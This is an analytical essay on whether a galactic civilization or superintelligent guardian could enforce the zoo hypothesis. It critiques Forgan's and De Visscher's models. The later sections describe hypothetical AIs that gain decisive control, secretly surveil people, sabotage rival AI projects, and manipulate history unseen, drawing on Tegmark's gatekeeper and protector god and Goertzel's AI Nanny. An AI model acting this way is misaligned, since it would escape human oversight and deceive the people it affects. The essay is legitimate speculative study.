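Forgan's numbers contain an error that weakens these results. Early in the sparse runs, he finds an *H* of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs, which he converts into about 50 million years of signalling before the next civilization can listen. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, and light crosses 45 kiloparsecs in about 146,000 years. That is the longest signalling time an *H* of 2,000 can represent, and the time would be shorter for civilizations far apart. Forgan's figure of 50 million years would require light to travel about one kiloparsec per million years, roughly 300 times slower than it does.

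The error probably affects the simulations as well as the conversion. Two civilizations that arise 10 million years apart anywhere in the Galaxy should have an *H* of more than 9 million, so a value of 2,000 doesn't fit a gap that long. In the ring model, no two civilizations are more than 18 kiloparsecs apart, so *H* cannot fall below −324, while typical gaps between arrivals would give values in the thousands or millions. Forgan reports positive and negative values of about the same size, which would not be possible at the correct speed.

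A typical pair of civilizations in the ring is about 10 kiloparsecs (33,000 light-years) apart, so a link usually breaks only if two successive civilizations arise within about 33,000 years of each other. With the wider spread of arrival dates, the expected number of broken links per run is about 0.06 for 100 civilizations, 6 for 1,000 and 600 for 10,000. The chain would therefore usually be unbroken in a small population but not in a large one, although about 94% of the links would hold even with 10,000 civilizations.

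A broken link also doesn't necessarily free anyone from the rule. Suppose two civilizations arise 10,000 years apart on opposite sides of the Galaxy, 100 million years after the first one. Neither could have influenced the other in time, so the chain is broken. But if the first civilization still exists, its signals reached both locations long before the two civilizations arose.

Forgan acknowledges that a sufficiently long-lived civilization could repair the chain wherever it broke. He sets this exception aside because such a civilization would have to arise early, which he considers improbable, but it is the case that matters for a singleton. At the correct speed of light, a surviving first civilization would have little trouble being heard. If the second arises 380 million years later on average, the chance that it arises too soon to hear the first is about one in 11,000. With the shorter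 average gap of about 20 million years, the chance is about one in 700.

The durable civilization also does not have to be the first to arise. If 1% of civilizations can last for billions of years and 1,000 arise, the chance that none of them is durable is about one in 23,000. Civilizations that died out before the first durable one arose matter to the quarantine only if they left something for humans to find. As Forgan points out, nobody knows whether any civilization can last that long. But if some can, an early durable one is more likely in a crowded Galaxy.

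### One club or several cliques

Forgan's second paper, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, came out online in 2016 and in print in 2017. It counts groups of civilizations with a common cultural influence, and no longer requires that influence to pass from each civilization to the next. The program sorts civilizations by arrival date and makes the earliest one the leader of a group. A later civilization joins if the leader's signals could reach its planet before that civilization arose, provided that both last long enough to communicate. The earliest civilization left out then leads a new group, and this repeats until every civilization belongs to a group. Forgan calls the result a Galactic Club if there is only one group, and cliques if there are several.

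Forgan placed the civilizations in a ring between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre and ran each setting 30 times. He first gave them lifetimes of about 100,000 years. The best case for a club was a large population that arose almost together, with a standard deviation of a million years in arrival dates. Even then, the number of groups levelled off at about three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilization was its own group until the population passed 300.

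Next he fixed the population at 500 and varied the lifetimes. A single group formed only if civilizations lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. But the paper's abstract gives the required average as several million years, and according to its conclusion, all civilizations must last much longer than a million years.

The longer figures fit the model's rules better. A leader that lasts 100,000 years can recruit only civilizations that arise during its lifetime, or soon afterwards if messages still in transit count. Three such leaders would together cover well under a million years, but most of the civilizations arise over several million. With the narrowest spread, 500 civilizations would take about 6 million years to arise, and one leader would have to last nearly that long to recruit them all. So neither the minimum of three groups nor the 250,000-year threshold is a safe basis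 for judging the zoo hypothesis.

Forgan also concludes that a single ancient, long-lived civilization would still fail to unite the Galaxy. That would be a serious problem for a singleton, but his model doesn't show it. To represent such a civilization, he gave the population a low average lifetime with a large spread. This produces some long-lived civilizations, but doesn't ensure that the first is one of them.

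Under Forgan's rule for joining a group, a first civilization that survived throughout would recruit every civilization that arose more than about 65,000 years after it. With 500 civilizations and the narrowest spread of dates, the second arises about 300,000 years after the first on average, and at least one civilization would escape the first one's influence in only about one run in ten. That share would fall to about one run in a hundred with a standard deviation of 10 million years, and to one in a thousand with 100 million years. Forgan found that a club forms most easily when civilizations arise close together, but if the first one lasts, a club forms more easily when they arise further apart, as Hair's argument implies.

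The paper still influences how astronomers view the zoo hypothesis. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites it for the view that a galaxy-wide cultural hegemony is "somewhat contrived", given the Galaxy's size and the finite speed of light. That criticism is fair if short-lived civilizations have to hand a rule down to each other, but the speed of light is a much weaker objection if one civilization lasts.

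### Hearing a rule and obeying it

Forgan models whether a newcomer could hear from an older civilization, not whether it would obey. A message from the far side of the Galaxy might persuade a young civilization, but it could not stop one that disagreed. If the young civilization began broadcasting, its signals would take up to 65,000 years to reach the older one, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. By then the broadcasts could have crossed the Galaxy. To enforce a rule, the older civilization needs something in place nearby before the newcomer arises.

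*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) describes how the first civilization could gain control over all later ones. It sends probes at 1% of the speed of light to stars up to 100 light-years away. On arrival, each probe builds a factory from local material, and after about 1,000 years the factory sends out more probes. Because building takes much less time than travelling, the frontier moves at about 91% of the probes' speed and crosses the Galaxy in around 10 million years. If no other civilization arises during the expansion and the builders outlast it, they attain what Barlow calls "galactic hegemony". They would know of every civilization that arose later and could control its growth and activities.

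Probes need a much longer head start than messages. Over the 20 kiloparsecs of the earlier example, a probe at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 650,000 years, so a million-year head start is enough. A probe at 1% of the speed of light takes 6.5 million years and arrives far too late. Forgan also considered travel, but he set his lower limit on speed at humanity's record, which he put at about a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. A probe that slow would need 6.5 billion years. His conclusion that physical presence could "essentially" never establish hegemony in the sparse runs is therefore weak evidence about a civilization with faster probes.

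The length of the head start also matters more here. The chance that a second civilization appears within Barlow's 10 million years is about 3% if the average gap between the first and second is 380 million years, and about 35% if it is a little over 20 million. Hair and Andrew Hedman later modelled settlers who spread more slowly, taking up to 50 million years to fill the Galaxy. At that pace, with the shorter average gap, a second civilization would probably arise before the first had finished.

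Barlow proposes that a probe that finds complex life might report it and await instructions, doing nothing else. That order could be a first step toward a zoo. But he also suggests that the earliest outposts ask Earth every hundred years whether to continue, and that the project shut down after 1,000 years without a positive reply. A network with this safeguard would not last long after its builders died out. Hair's long-dead first civilization could leave behind an enforced rule only if its machines kept working after it was gone.

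Existing outposts would have an advantage over rival probes. Barlow explains that a probe has to slow down when it reaches a star, which takes a great deal of energy and makes it easy to detect. It also arrives with little fuel, so whoever already controls the system could quarantine or disable it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), star systems appear easier to defend than to attack, so the first to settle them could keep control. But the defenders would need to act early. Kipping reports that Forgan found in 2019 that machines designed to hunt self-replicating probes would generally not reduce the probes' numbers by much. These defenses also would not stop a radio message, which doesn't slow down on arrival.

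### Would it have to control the whole Galaxy?

Several other studies cast doubt on whether a single civilization could hold the Galaxy permanently. Turner (2017), in *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk*, argues that interactions would probably stop colonization from filling the Galaxy, even if long-lived civilizations were common. In the simulations of *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), a civilization could colonize the whole Galaxy only if each settled planet could found more than three others, and it kept the whole Galaxy indefinitely only if that number was unlimited. In one run, the dominant civilization left a small one undisturbed because it had no interest in taking it over. The paper counts this as support for the zoo hypothesis, but that lack of interest does not require the dominant civilization to hide.

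*Against the Empire* (2008) suggests that interstellar empires may be unfeasible and that advanced civilizations may resemble compact city-states. A city-state might not want to police anyone. But these arguments mainly concern populations that settle and govern planets, and an enforcer could operate with a much smaller presence. Barlow's factories would use at most a handful of minor planets and comets per system, and nobody would have to live there.

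Control of the whole Galaxy may also be unnecessary. Barlow considers a Galaxy divided into zones, each under a different civilization. If a new civilization arises every 100,000 years and civilizations last about 2 million years or more, for example, his formula implies that their zones would cover most of the Galaxy. They might eventually negotiate borders, and Earth would then lie in just one zone. He says this weakens some objections to the zoo hypothesis, because only one civilization would have to choose to leave Earth alone. A reader of Centauri Dreams made the same suggestion and compared it to the Monroe Doctrine, by which the United States warned European powers not to interfere in the Americas.

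Borders would do more to prevent interference than to hide other civilizations from Earth. If civilizations stay out of each other's territory, nobody from outside the local territory lands on Earth. But their transmissions and visible engineering would still be detectable here, so the civilization enforcing the quarantine would have to persuade or force its neighbours to hide them. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* similarly argues that Earth may well lie in the territory of a clique that forbids contact, but that a neighbouring clique could ignore the ban with impunity.

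### An imposed rule

Forgan allows that a common policy could emerge later, when separate cliques meet. He expects them to hold very different views on the rights of sentient beings, and his model cannot predict how they would settle their differences. They might accept that they disagree, and a clique that respected a ban on contact might abandon it as new members joined or its circumstances changed. Only a few of the possible outcomes would produce a zoo. Forgan therefore concludes that if a single galactic culture maintains one, the rule was most likely imposed by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of much of the Galaxy.

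If one enforcer imposes the rule, the other cultures don't all need the same motive for obeying it. The 20 million cultures that the reader of Centauri Dreams imagined could change as often as they liked, provided none could act on a decision to contact Earth. The enforcer's own motive would still have to last. If it could contain every breach by others, *N* in the earlier formula would fall to one. A billion-year quarantine would then have at least an even chance of surviving if the enforcer abandoned the rule, on average, no more than once in about 1.4 billion years.

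## The case that a single superintelligence removes the problem

A galactic enforcer would have to keep one purpose for up to a billion years. No human institution has come close to that, but a machine might manage it. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, argues that a network of merged artificial intelligences would contain nobody who could break a hidden quarantine. This is the most explicit version of a more general three-step argument.

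### Consent, enforcement and long life

Crawford doubts the zoo hypothesis because many civilizations would have to keep the same rules. Under Bostrom's singleton, the argument goes, only one party decides whether anyone contacts Earth. Stapledon's quarrelling worlds could have run a zoo if one of them had always had final authority over the others.

Enforcement then replaces the agreement that Ball's zoo relied on. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) explains the principle with game theory. Cooperation lasts when it is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which any party that changed its strategy would end up worse off. Large groups often reach such an equilibrium by giving some power to a higher level that punishes cheaters. Citizens accept a government that enforces laws, and the body's immune system kills cells that turn cancerous. A guardian would police civilizations in the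 same way.

Tegmark adds that a hierarchy is stable only if the equilibrium also holds between its levels, since citizens who get too little from a government may overthrow it. But he notes that some members, such as the citizens of North Korea and the cells of a human body, cannot leave their hierarchies. A superintelligence might be so far ahead of its subjects that it would not need their loyalty, because they would be too weak to resist it.

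Finally, an AI need not die, and its values need not change as a culture's do. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* says death naturally limits how long any set of values lasts, because new generations replace the old, but digital beings would not have to die. People could also store the AI that first enforced a constitution and reload it later to check whether its successors still kept to their original goals. Forethought compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution.

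Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed statements of a wide variety of goals, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

For a zoo, the difference between millions and trillions of years matters a great deal. If a guardian abandons its rule at a constant average rate of once in ten million years, a million-year quarantine has a 90% chance of surviving, but a billion-year one has practically none. If the rate is once in a trillion years, the billion-year quarantine has a 99.9% chance. Finnveden and colleagues are also describing what technology would allow, and the same technology could preserve a policy of contacting everyone just as reliably.

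### De Visscher's simulation

De Visscher, a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, first estimated how likely it is that the Galaxy's prevailing intelligence is artificial. He used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations at any one time. It multiplies the rate of star formation by how many stars have planets, how many of those planets are habitable, how often life, intelligence and interstellar communication arise, and how long communicating civilizations last.

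Most of these quantities are very uncertain, so he drew each one at random from a wide range and repeated the calculation 100,000 times. In each run he calculated the number of biological civilizations and the number of AIs. He treated the development of a communicating AI as an extra step, as unlikely as the step from intelligence to interstellar communication. If 1% of intelligent species learned to communicate between stars, for example, only 0.01% would build an AI that could do so. But in the base case AIs also lasted longer, with a median lifetime of a million years against a thousand for biological civilizations. The two effects roughly cancelled out, giving a median of 0.68 AIs and 0.46 biological civilizations in the Galaxy.

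He then classed the Galaxy in each run as dominated by AI if the number of AIs was above one, as biological if only the biological number was, and as empty if neither was.

| Scenario | Median biological lifetime | Median AI lifetime | AI dominates | Biology dominates | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Long-lived biology | 1 million years | 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
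| Long-lived AI | 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

Less generous assumptions lower the figures. When De Visscher allowed for planets losing their atmospheres, which would make habitable worlds scarcer, AI dominated in about 25% of runs and the Galaxy was empty in 62%. When he made the origin of life extremely improbable, the Galaxy was empty in about 95% of runs, AI dominated in 3.5%, and biology dominated in 1.5%.

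"Dominates" is a strong word for what De Visscher counted. His rule classes a run with two AIs and a million biological civilizations as dominated by AI, so the 48.2% is the chance that the number of AIs exceeds one. In the second scenario, the median number of biological civilizations is 68, about a hundred times the median for AIs, yet AI's share of runs hardly changes. Only sampling error could have changed it, because De Visscher altered nothing about the AIs and his rule ignores the number of biological civilizations.

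He defends the rule by arguing that AIs would spread much faster than their makers. To survive disasters such as gamma-ray bursts, an AI would send sentries perhaps tens of thousands of light-years away at a significant fraction of the speed of light, then fill in the space between. This is a reasonable guess about an AI that needs backups, and Barlow's probes show how such an expansion might work. But the simulation does not model travel, so the argument supports only an interpretation of its results.

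### Where the merger comes from

The AIs in the simulation don't merge, either. The scenario most favourable to AI has a median of 103 AIs in the Galaxy, and the usual objection, that a quarantine needs everyone's compliance, applies to them as to any other civilizations. Long lifespans strengthen the objection, because the longer AIs last, the more of them exist at the same time.

De Visscher makes a separate assumption that a hundred AIs would become one network. If two AIs met, he writes, "it can be assumed" that each would try to absorb the other's intelligence and that they would merge in the process. He says the advantages would far outweigh those of any other strategy, but he does not describe the other strategies or compare them. He introduces this part of the paper as "speculative at best". The 48.2% and 75.0% figures are therefore not evidence that AIs merge, and a reader can accept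 both and still reject the claim about rogues.

His account of what an AI would want gives the assumption some support. He imagines a species that sends out a self-replicating AI to find and transform habitable planets, with orders to maximize the species' chance of survival. To carry out those orders, the AI would also try to preserve itself and become more intelligent. Absorbing another mind would help increase its intelligence, but an AI from elsewhere would have its own makers to protect, so joining it could put the original orders at risk. An AI that cared about those orders might prefer to trade information and keep its distance.

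Two minds that each hope to absorb the other could also end up fighting. This might not matter much for a zoo, because if the stronger AI absorbed the weaker one completely, one agency would remain, just as if they had merged willingly. The difficulty comes before they meet, when either can still send a message to Earth without asking anyone.

De Visscher says, though, that if every AI in the Galaxy has merged, his hypothesis resolves the main weakness of the zoo hypothesis, the danger from "a single rogue alien species". But he also expects AIs to ignore biological species, or at most study them, because such species would be neither a threat nor a resource. Nobody would then restrain the biological civilizations, which typically number in the dozens in his second scenario, and many of them could be rogues.

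He thinks humanity has seen no sign of his AIs because detectable signals waste resources and an efficient AI would avoid sending any, not because the AIs are hiding. Like Corbet's limit on technology, this could explain their silence without a rule that someone might break. It is more an alternative to the zoo hypothesis than a repair of it.

De Visscher briefly suggests a version with a real zoo, in which an AI deliberately leaves humanity alone so that humans will develop their own AI, whose algorithms might be different enough to be worth absorbing. A keeper with this motive would have good reason to drive biological civilizations away from Earth, since contact could make humanity's AI less original. He does not discuss this, but it would close the gap in his argument. The quarantine would also end once humanity's AI was good enough, because the keeper would have no further reason to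 maintain it.

### Three designs for a guardian

Other writers have proposed three designs for AIs on Earth whose job includes policing. Two of them, the gatekeeper and the protector god, are among the twelve futures in Tegmark's book, which Conn (2017) summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Both are much closer to Ball's idea than the book's "Zookeeper" future, which is not relevant here despite its name, because its AI keeps some humans who know they are captives and lament it.

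The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. The gatekeeper would monitor people with the least intrusive surveillance it could devise and begin by spreading the view that humans should run their own affairs. If some researchers still tried to build a superintelligence, it would try to discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work. It might use nanotechnology to erase their progress from their computers and brains.

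Tegmark thinks this sabotage could go virtually unnoticed, but the gatekeeper doesn't generally have to hide. He expects the decision to build one to be controversial, so people would presumably know about it, at least at first. The gatekeeper would not care what else humans did and would let them cause great suffering or go extinct. Critics could also object that it would hold back technology forever and might trap humanity in the Solar System.

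The protector god has much wider powers. It is essentially omniscient and omnipotent, and it tries to make humans happy while letting them feel in control of their own lives. In the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that looks like luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

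To stay hidden, the protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers at Bletchley Park know about German submarine attacks in advance but act on only some of them to protect their secret. He gives the protector god no explicit rule about rival AIs, but he says it may limit human technology to keep its own far enough ahead to remain undetected. That policy would probably rule out a second superintelligence, since one would be the most likely thing to expose the protector god.

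Tegmark says the protector god resembles the AI Nanny proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, except that the protector god hides. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wanted protection from dangerous technology while people worked out how to create a far more powerful AI safely. He imagined a mildly superhuman system, about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

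The nanny would work in the open, and Goertzel wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. Its mandate would cover rivals, because it would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. When critics asked how it would recognize an AI smarter than itself in time, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps.

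Goertzel's AI nanny would also have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel allowed that people might launch the nanny again if they were not ready by then, but a billion-year quarantine would take five million such terms. His follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that holds off runaway machine intelligence forever, which is closer to what a zoo needs.

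None of the three guardians, as described, would maintain a quarantine. The nanny rules openly, the gatekeeper blocks a whole branch of human technology, and the protector god constantly meddles in history, the kind of secret dabbling that Ball distinguished from his zoo. All three interfere with humans because humans are the ones they have to control. A guardian that policed other civilizations instead could, in principle, stay as hidden from humans as the protector god while using the gatekeeper's surveillance and sabotage against those civilizations.

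But then it would lose an advantage that all three designs rely on, which is that the AI is much more intelligent than the humans it watches. A zoo's guardian would have to control civilizations that might have superintelligences of their own. Goertzel comes close to admitting this in his reply to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel says the argument applies to AIs competing with rough equals, so it would not apply to the nanny unless someone slipped a rival past its defences "or it encountered alien minds", as a galactic guardian routinely would.

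### No defectors by definition

A shorter argument needs only Bostrom's definition of a singleton as a power that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A successful rebel would be a threat it had failed to prevent, so a singleton has no successful rebels, however many civilizations it rules and whatever they want. If a rebel does succeed, the power it defeated was not a singleton, or had stopped being one.

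The logic is sound, but only because the guardian is defined as a power that keeps control, just as an unsinkable ship by definition never sinks. This doesn't show that any real power would fit the definition. If a power ruled the Galaxy for 100 million years and then lost control, the quarantine would fail without contradicting the definition. The dispute is therefore about whether such a power can arise and last.

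Bostrom treats both as open questions. He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, states and international organizations, and to technologies such as reliable lie detection. But he expects cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form. Tegmark is less committed. He writes that a single power would be likelier if an AI went from below human ability to far above it within days, because its competitors would have no time to catch up. If the change took decades, several powers would probably share control. He reports that well-known researchers disagree about which to expect.

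Even if Bostrom is right about Earth, unifying each civilization separately would not be enough to maintain a zoo. If a hundred civilizations in the Galaxy each formed a world government or handed power to a superintelligence, there would still be a hundred independent decision-makers. Unification would help a little, because factions inside each civilization could no longer act alone. To do better, the hundred powers would have to merge, as De Visscher assumes, or one would have to get far enough ahead to control the others from the start, as in Barlow's scheme.

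Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", which could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. But preventing internal challenges is already half of a singleton's definition, so his condition restates a requirement without making it more likely to be met.

*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* suggests one way control could lapse. In its simulations, civilizations that had filled the Galaxy often kept only the planets best suited to life, leaving large empty regions where a newcomer could arise. Unlike the simulated settlers, which needed habitable planets, an AI could station itself almost anywhere.

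The definition also covers less than a quarantine requires. A government can be safe from a coup and still fail to stop smuggling, and a singleton's supremacy could be just as secure if an enthusiast with a transmitter told humanity everything. Bostrom also requires control over matters such as taxation and territory, but that control need not extend to every transmitter. An accidental leak, such as a drifting speck of alloy, would not challenge the singleton's authority at all. To maintain a quarantine, a singleton would have to be able to contain every breach and want to do so.

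### What the argument gains

Moving the dispute from everyone's motives to one power's abilities is still progress. Fifty years after Hart's paper, nobody has a theory that predicts universal restraint. The case for a guardian replaces the need for one with a short list of conditions:

- One agency gains control over everyone able to reach Earth before any of them makes contact.
- It wants humanity left alone and unaware.
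- It goes on wanting this for as long as the quarantine has to last.
- Its own distant parts carry out its orders.
- It can contain every breach, including the ones that nobody intended.

People can examine these conditions one at a time, and for some of them there is relevant evidence, such as the length of a head start for the first and research on whether AI systems keep their goals for the third. The number of conditions also doesn't grow with the number of civilizations. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third, whether the Galaxy contained ten civilizations or ten thousand. The original zoo hypothesis needs every civilization to comply, so going from ten independent civilizations to ten thousand would have made the quarantine almost certain to fail.

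Those percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can yet seriously estimate any of the five. Experts disagree about how hard it would be to build even a modest guardian. Goertzel thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a friendly AI, meaning one that stays good for humans while improving itself without limit. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

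The number of civilizations can also come back through the last condition. If the guardian stops each attempted breach with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all *M* attempts is

*q*^*M*

A guardian that stops 99% of attempts has a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row, the same as the chance that a hundred civilizations would all keep the rule if each were 99% reliable. To have even odds of stopping all of ten thousand attempts, it could miss no more than about one in 14,000. It might improve with practice, or it might frighten most civilizations out of trying, which would make *M* small. But a crowded Galaxy would still tend to produce more attempts than an empty one. Saying the guardian can prevent *any* threat sets *q* to exactly one, the only value at which the number of attempts doesn't matter.

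## Rival AI builders as the new defectors

The most dangerous breach a guardian would have to prevent is the creation of a second superintelligence. A stray message can break the quarantine once, but a second superintelligence could leave the guardian unable to stop anyone. The motives of every civilization would then matter again, as they did in Ball's zoo. Sceptics can therefore argue that the quarantine would still need universal compliance, but now from every person, company or state able to create a superintelligence outside the guardian's control.

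Rival builders could live on the guardian's home planet, in another civilization, or on Earth. Those on Earth are the most awkward, because the guardian has to control them without letting them discover it.

### Prevent, tolerate or bargain

The guardian could try to prevent rivals from being built. It could openly inspect other civilizations' laboratories and threaten to destroy any forbidden project, without anyone on Earth knowing. But it could not threaten people on Earth without revealing itself, so there it would have to rely on secret sabotage, like Tegmark's gatekeeper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states may use covert operations to degrade each other's training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. A guardian could presumably do the same with less risk of discovery.

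The risk would grow with repetition. Suppose half of all serious attempts to build a superintelligence would fail for ordinary technical reasons. Ten failures in a row would then happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, and engineers would start looking for a cause. They would probably suspect each other first. That might protect the guardian's secret, but a state that blamed a rival for wrecking its most important project might retaliate, and the guardian would have helped start a war among the people it was protecting.

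Prevention makes this version of the zoo hypothesis easier to test than Ball's. If a guardian prevents rivals on Earth, AI progress must stall before anyone builds a superintelligence. A stall would prove little, since a shortage of computing power or a political ban could also cause one. But a working superintelligence on Earth would rule out such a guardian, unless the guardian had secretly taken it over. The test may come soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down.

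If the guardian instead tolerated a second superintelligence, the quarantine would last only as long as the newcomer also kept the rule. Even a newcomer too weak to overthrow the guardian could still send humanity a message. If the guardian tolerated several of them and could not intercept their messages, each one would lower the odds of the quarantine holding, as each civilization did in the original zoo.

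It would be stranger for the guardian to tolerate a human-built superintelligence on Earth. That machine would belong to the guarded population, and it would be much better than humans at noticing anything odd in the sky or in lunar soil. Once it found the guardian, humans would stay ignorant only if it chose not to tell them.

The guardian could also offer a rival something in return for silence. How well this works depends on what the rival wants. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about how an AI built on Earth should treat more powerful beings, Bostrom (2024) observes that limited resources go a long way towards satisfying human values. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A superintelligence with similar goals would probably accept a secure share of the Galaxy and leave Earth alone. One that valued every extra galaxy as much as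 the first would be indifferent between those options, and slightly better odds would tempt it to fight.

But a bargain is an agreement between independent powers, and critics of the zoo hypothesis doubt that such agreements can last. A few superintelligences might monitor each other better than thousands of civilizations could, but every newcomer would still have to accept the terms, and the guardian might have to weaken them. Partial concealment would hardly work as a compromise between a guardian that wanted permanent concealment and a rival that wanted contact, but they might agree to reveal themselves at a later date, such as after another 10,000 years. De Visscher's merger would leave only one agency, but the two minds would first have to settle the same conflict, and the merged mind might care less about the quarantine than the guardian did.

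### Interfering in one matter only

Defenders can reply that a guardian needs to block only superintelligence. It could let humanity fight wars, cure diseases and explore the Solar System, and step in only when someone came close to building one. In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". Human keepers sometimes intervene just as narrowly. Wildlife authorities scatter bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and most people would still call the foxes wild.

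On a strict reading of non-interference, though, the minimal guardian violates it the first time its sabotage succeeds. On a looser reading, whether it interferes depends on how much it changes, and so on how much else the blocked technology would have affected.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are now hurrying to replace their own vulnerable systems by the first half of 2027. If a guardian had stopped anyone from building such capable models, those weaknesses might have stayed hidden for years.

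The guardian could limit its interference by blocking only the last step before superintelligence, but waiting that long might leave it little time to act. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so AI that replaces AI researchers and AI that surpasses everyone could arrive within about a year of each other. The guardian could act in that time if it already watched every laboratory, but not if it checked on Earth only every few centuries.

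The defence is more convincing about the past. Nobody on Earth could have built a superintelligence before computers, so a minimal guardian would have had no reason to interfere during some four billion years of life, including nearly all of human history. It would have met Ball's standard throughout that time. Once computers existed, though, it would have to keep blocking superintelligence for as long as the quarantine lasted, and a humanity held back in this way for a million years would have a very different history from one left alone. Such a guardian might stay hidden, but it would be closer to Ball's secret dabblers than to his zookeepers.

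### How large a lead would be enough

These choices assume that the guardian is already the only superintelligence. Its makers may have had competitors, and the guardian became a singleton only if its makers got far enough ahead to stop the rest. Earth is the only place where we can observe such a competition.

Bostrom argues that a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision, could give one agency a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. AI might locate nuclear submarines, pinpoint mobile missile launchers or make a missile defence effective, and a state with those abilities might no longer fear nuclear retaliation. They compare the advantage of a country with the only superintelligence to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

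A lead in building superintelligence is decisive only if the leader can disable its rivals before they catch up, and nobody knows how long that would take. A builder three months ahead would win if it could disable every rival project within a month of finishing its superintelligence, but if it needed two years, its rivals would have time to finish theirs.

An intelligence explosion could make a short lead more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback loop that could cause one. More capable AI does more of the work of AI research, this extra labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even without more computers. Davidson thinks recent evidence shows that the link between more capable AI and extra research labour is much stronger than he had believed. He is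 less sure about the link between extra labour and total research effort, because researchers need computers for their experiments and could run short of them. He considers an explosion far from inevitable.

If capability doubles at a steady pace, a follower three months behind always trails by the same factor. If growth accelerates, the factor increases. In a simple model of an explosion, capability is proportional to 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the time left before the curve shoots up to infinity. The leader's capability divided by that of a follower three months behind is then

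(*τ* + 3)/*τ*

with *τ* measured in months on the leader's curve. A year before the explosion, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.25. With a month left the factor is 4, and with a week left it is about 14. The leader could therefore outgrow its rivals without attacking any of them. Real progress would run into some limit, though, and once the leader levelled off, the follower would reach the same level three months later. The leader would have to stop the follower before then.

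A careful builder might also use up its lead on safety. In an appendix to the 2024 draft, Bostrom imagines a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor. The developer works out how to build a superintelligence, then pauses for six months to test its safety mechanisms. He uses the example to argue that voluntary pauses tend to limit themselves, because competitors eventually catch up. This puts two of a guardian's conditions in conflict. Its makers need time to ensure that it will want to leave young civilizations alone, but the longer they take, the more likely someone else is to finish a second superintelligence.

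### Sabotage and theft

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would let a rival get so far ahead. Other states would have reason to stop it because it might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

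Their historical examples are less reassuring. They mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large arsenals. States may fear a rival's breakthrough and still decide that stopping it is not worth the consequences.

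*Superintelligence Strategy* also assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage stays stable only if AI projects are highly visible and vulnerable. They probably are today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to spy on and sabotage each other's projects.

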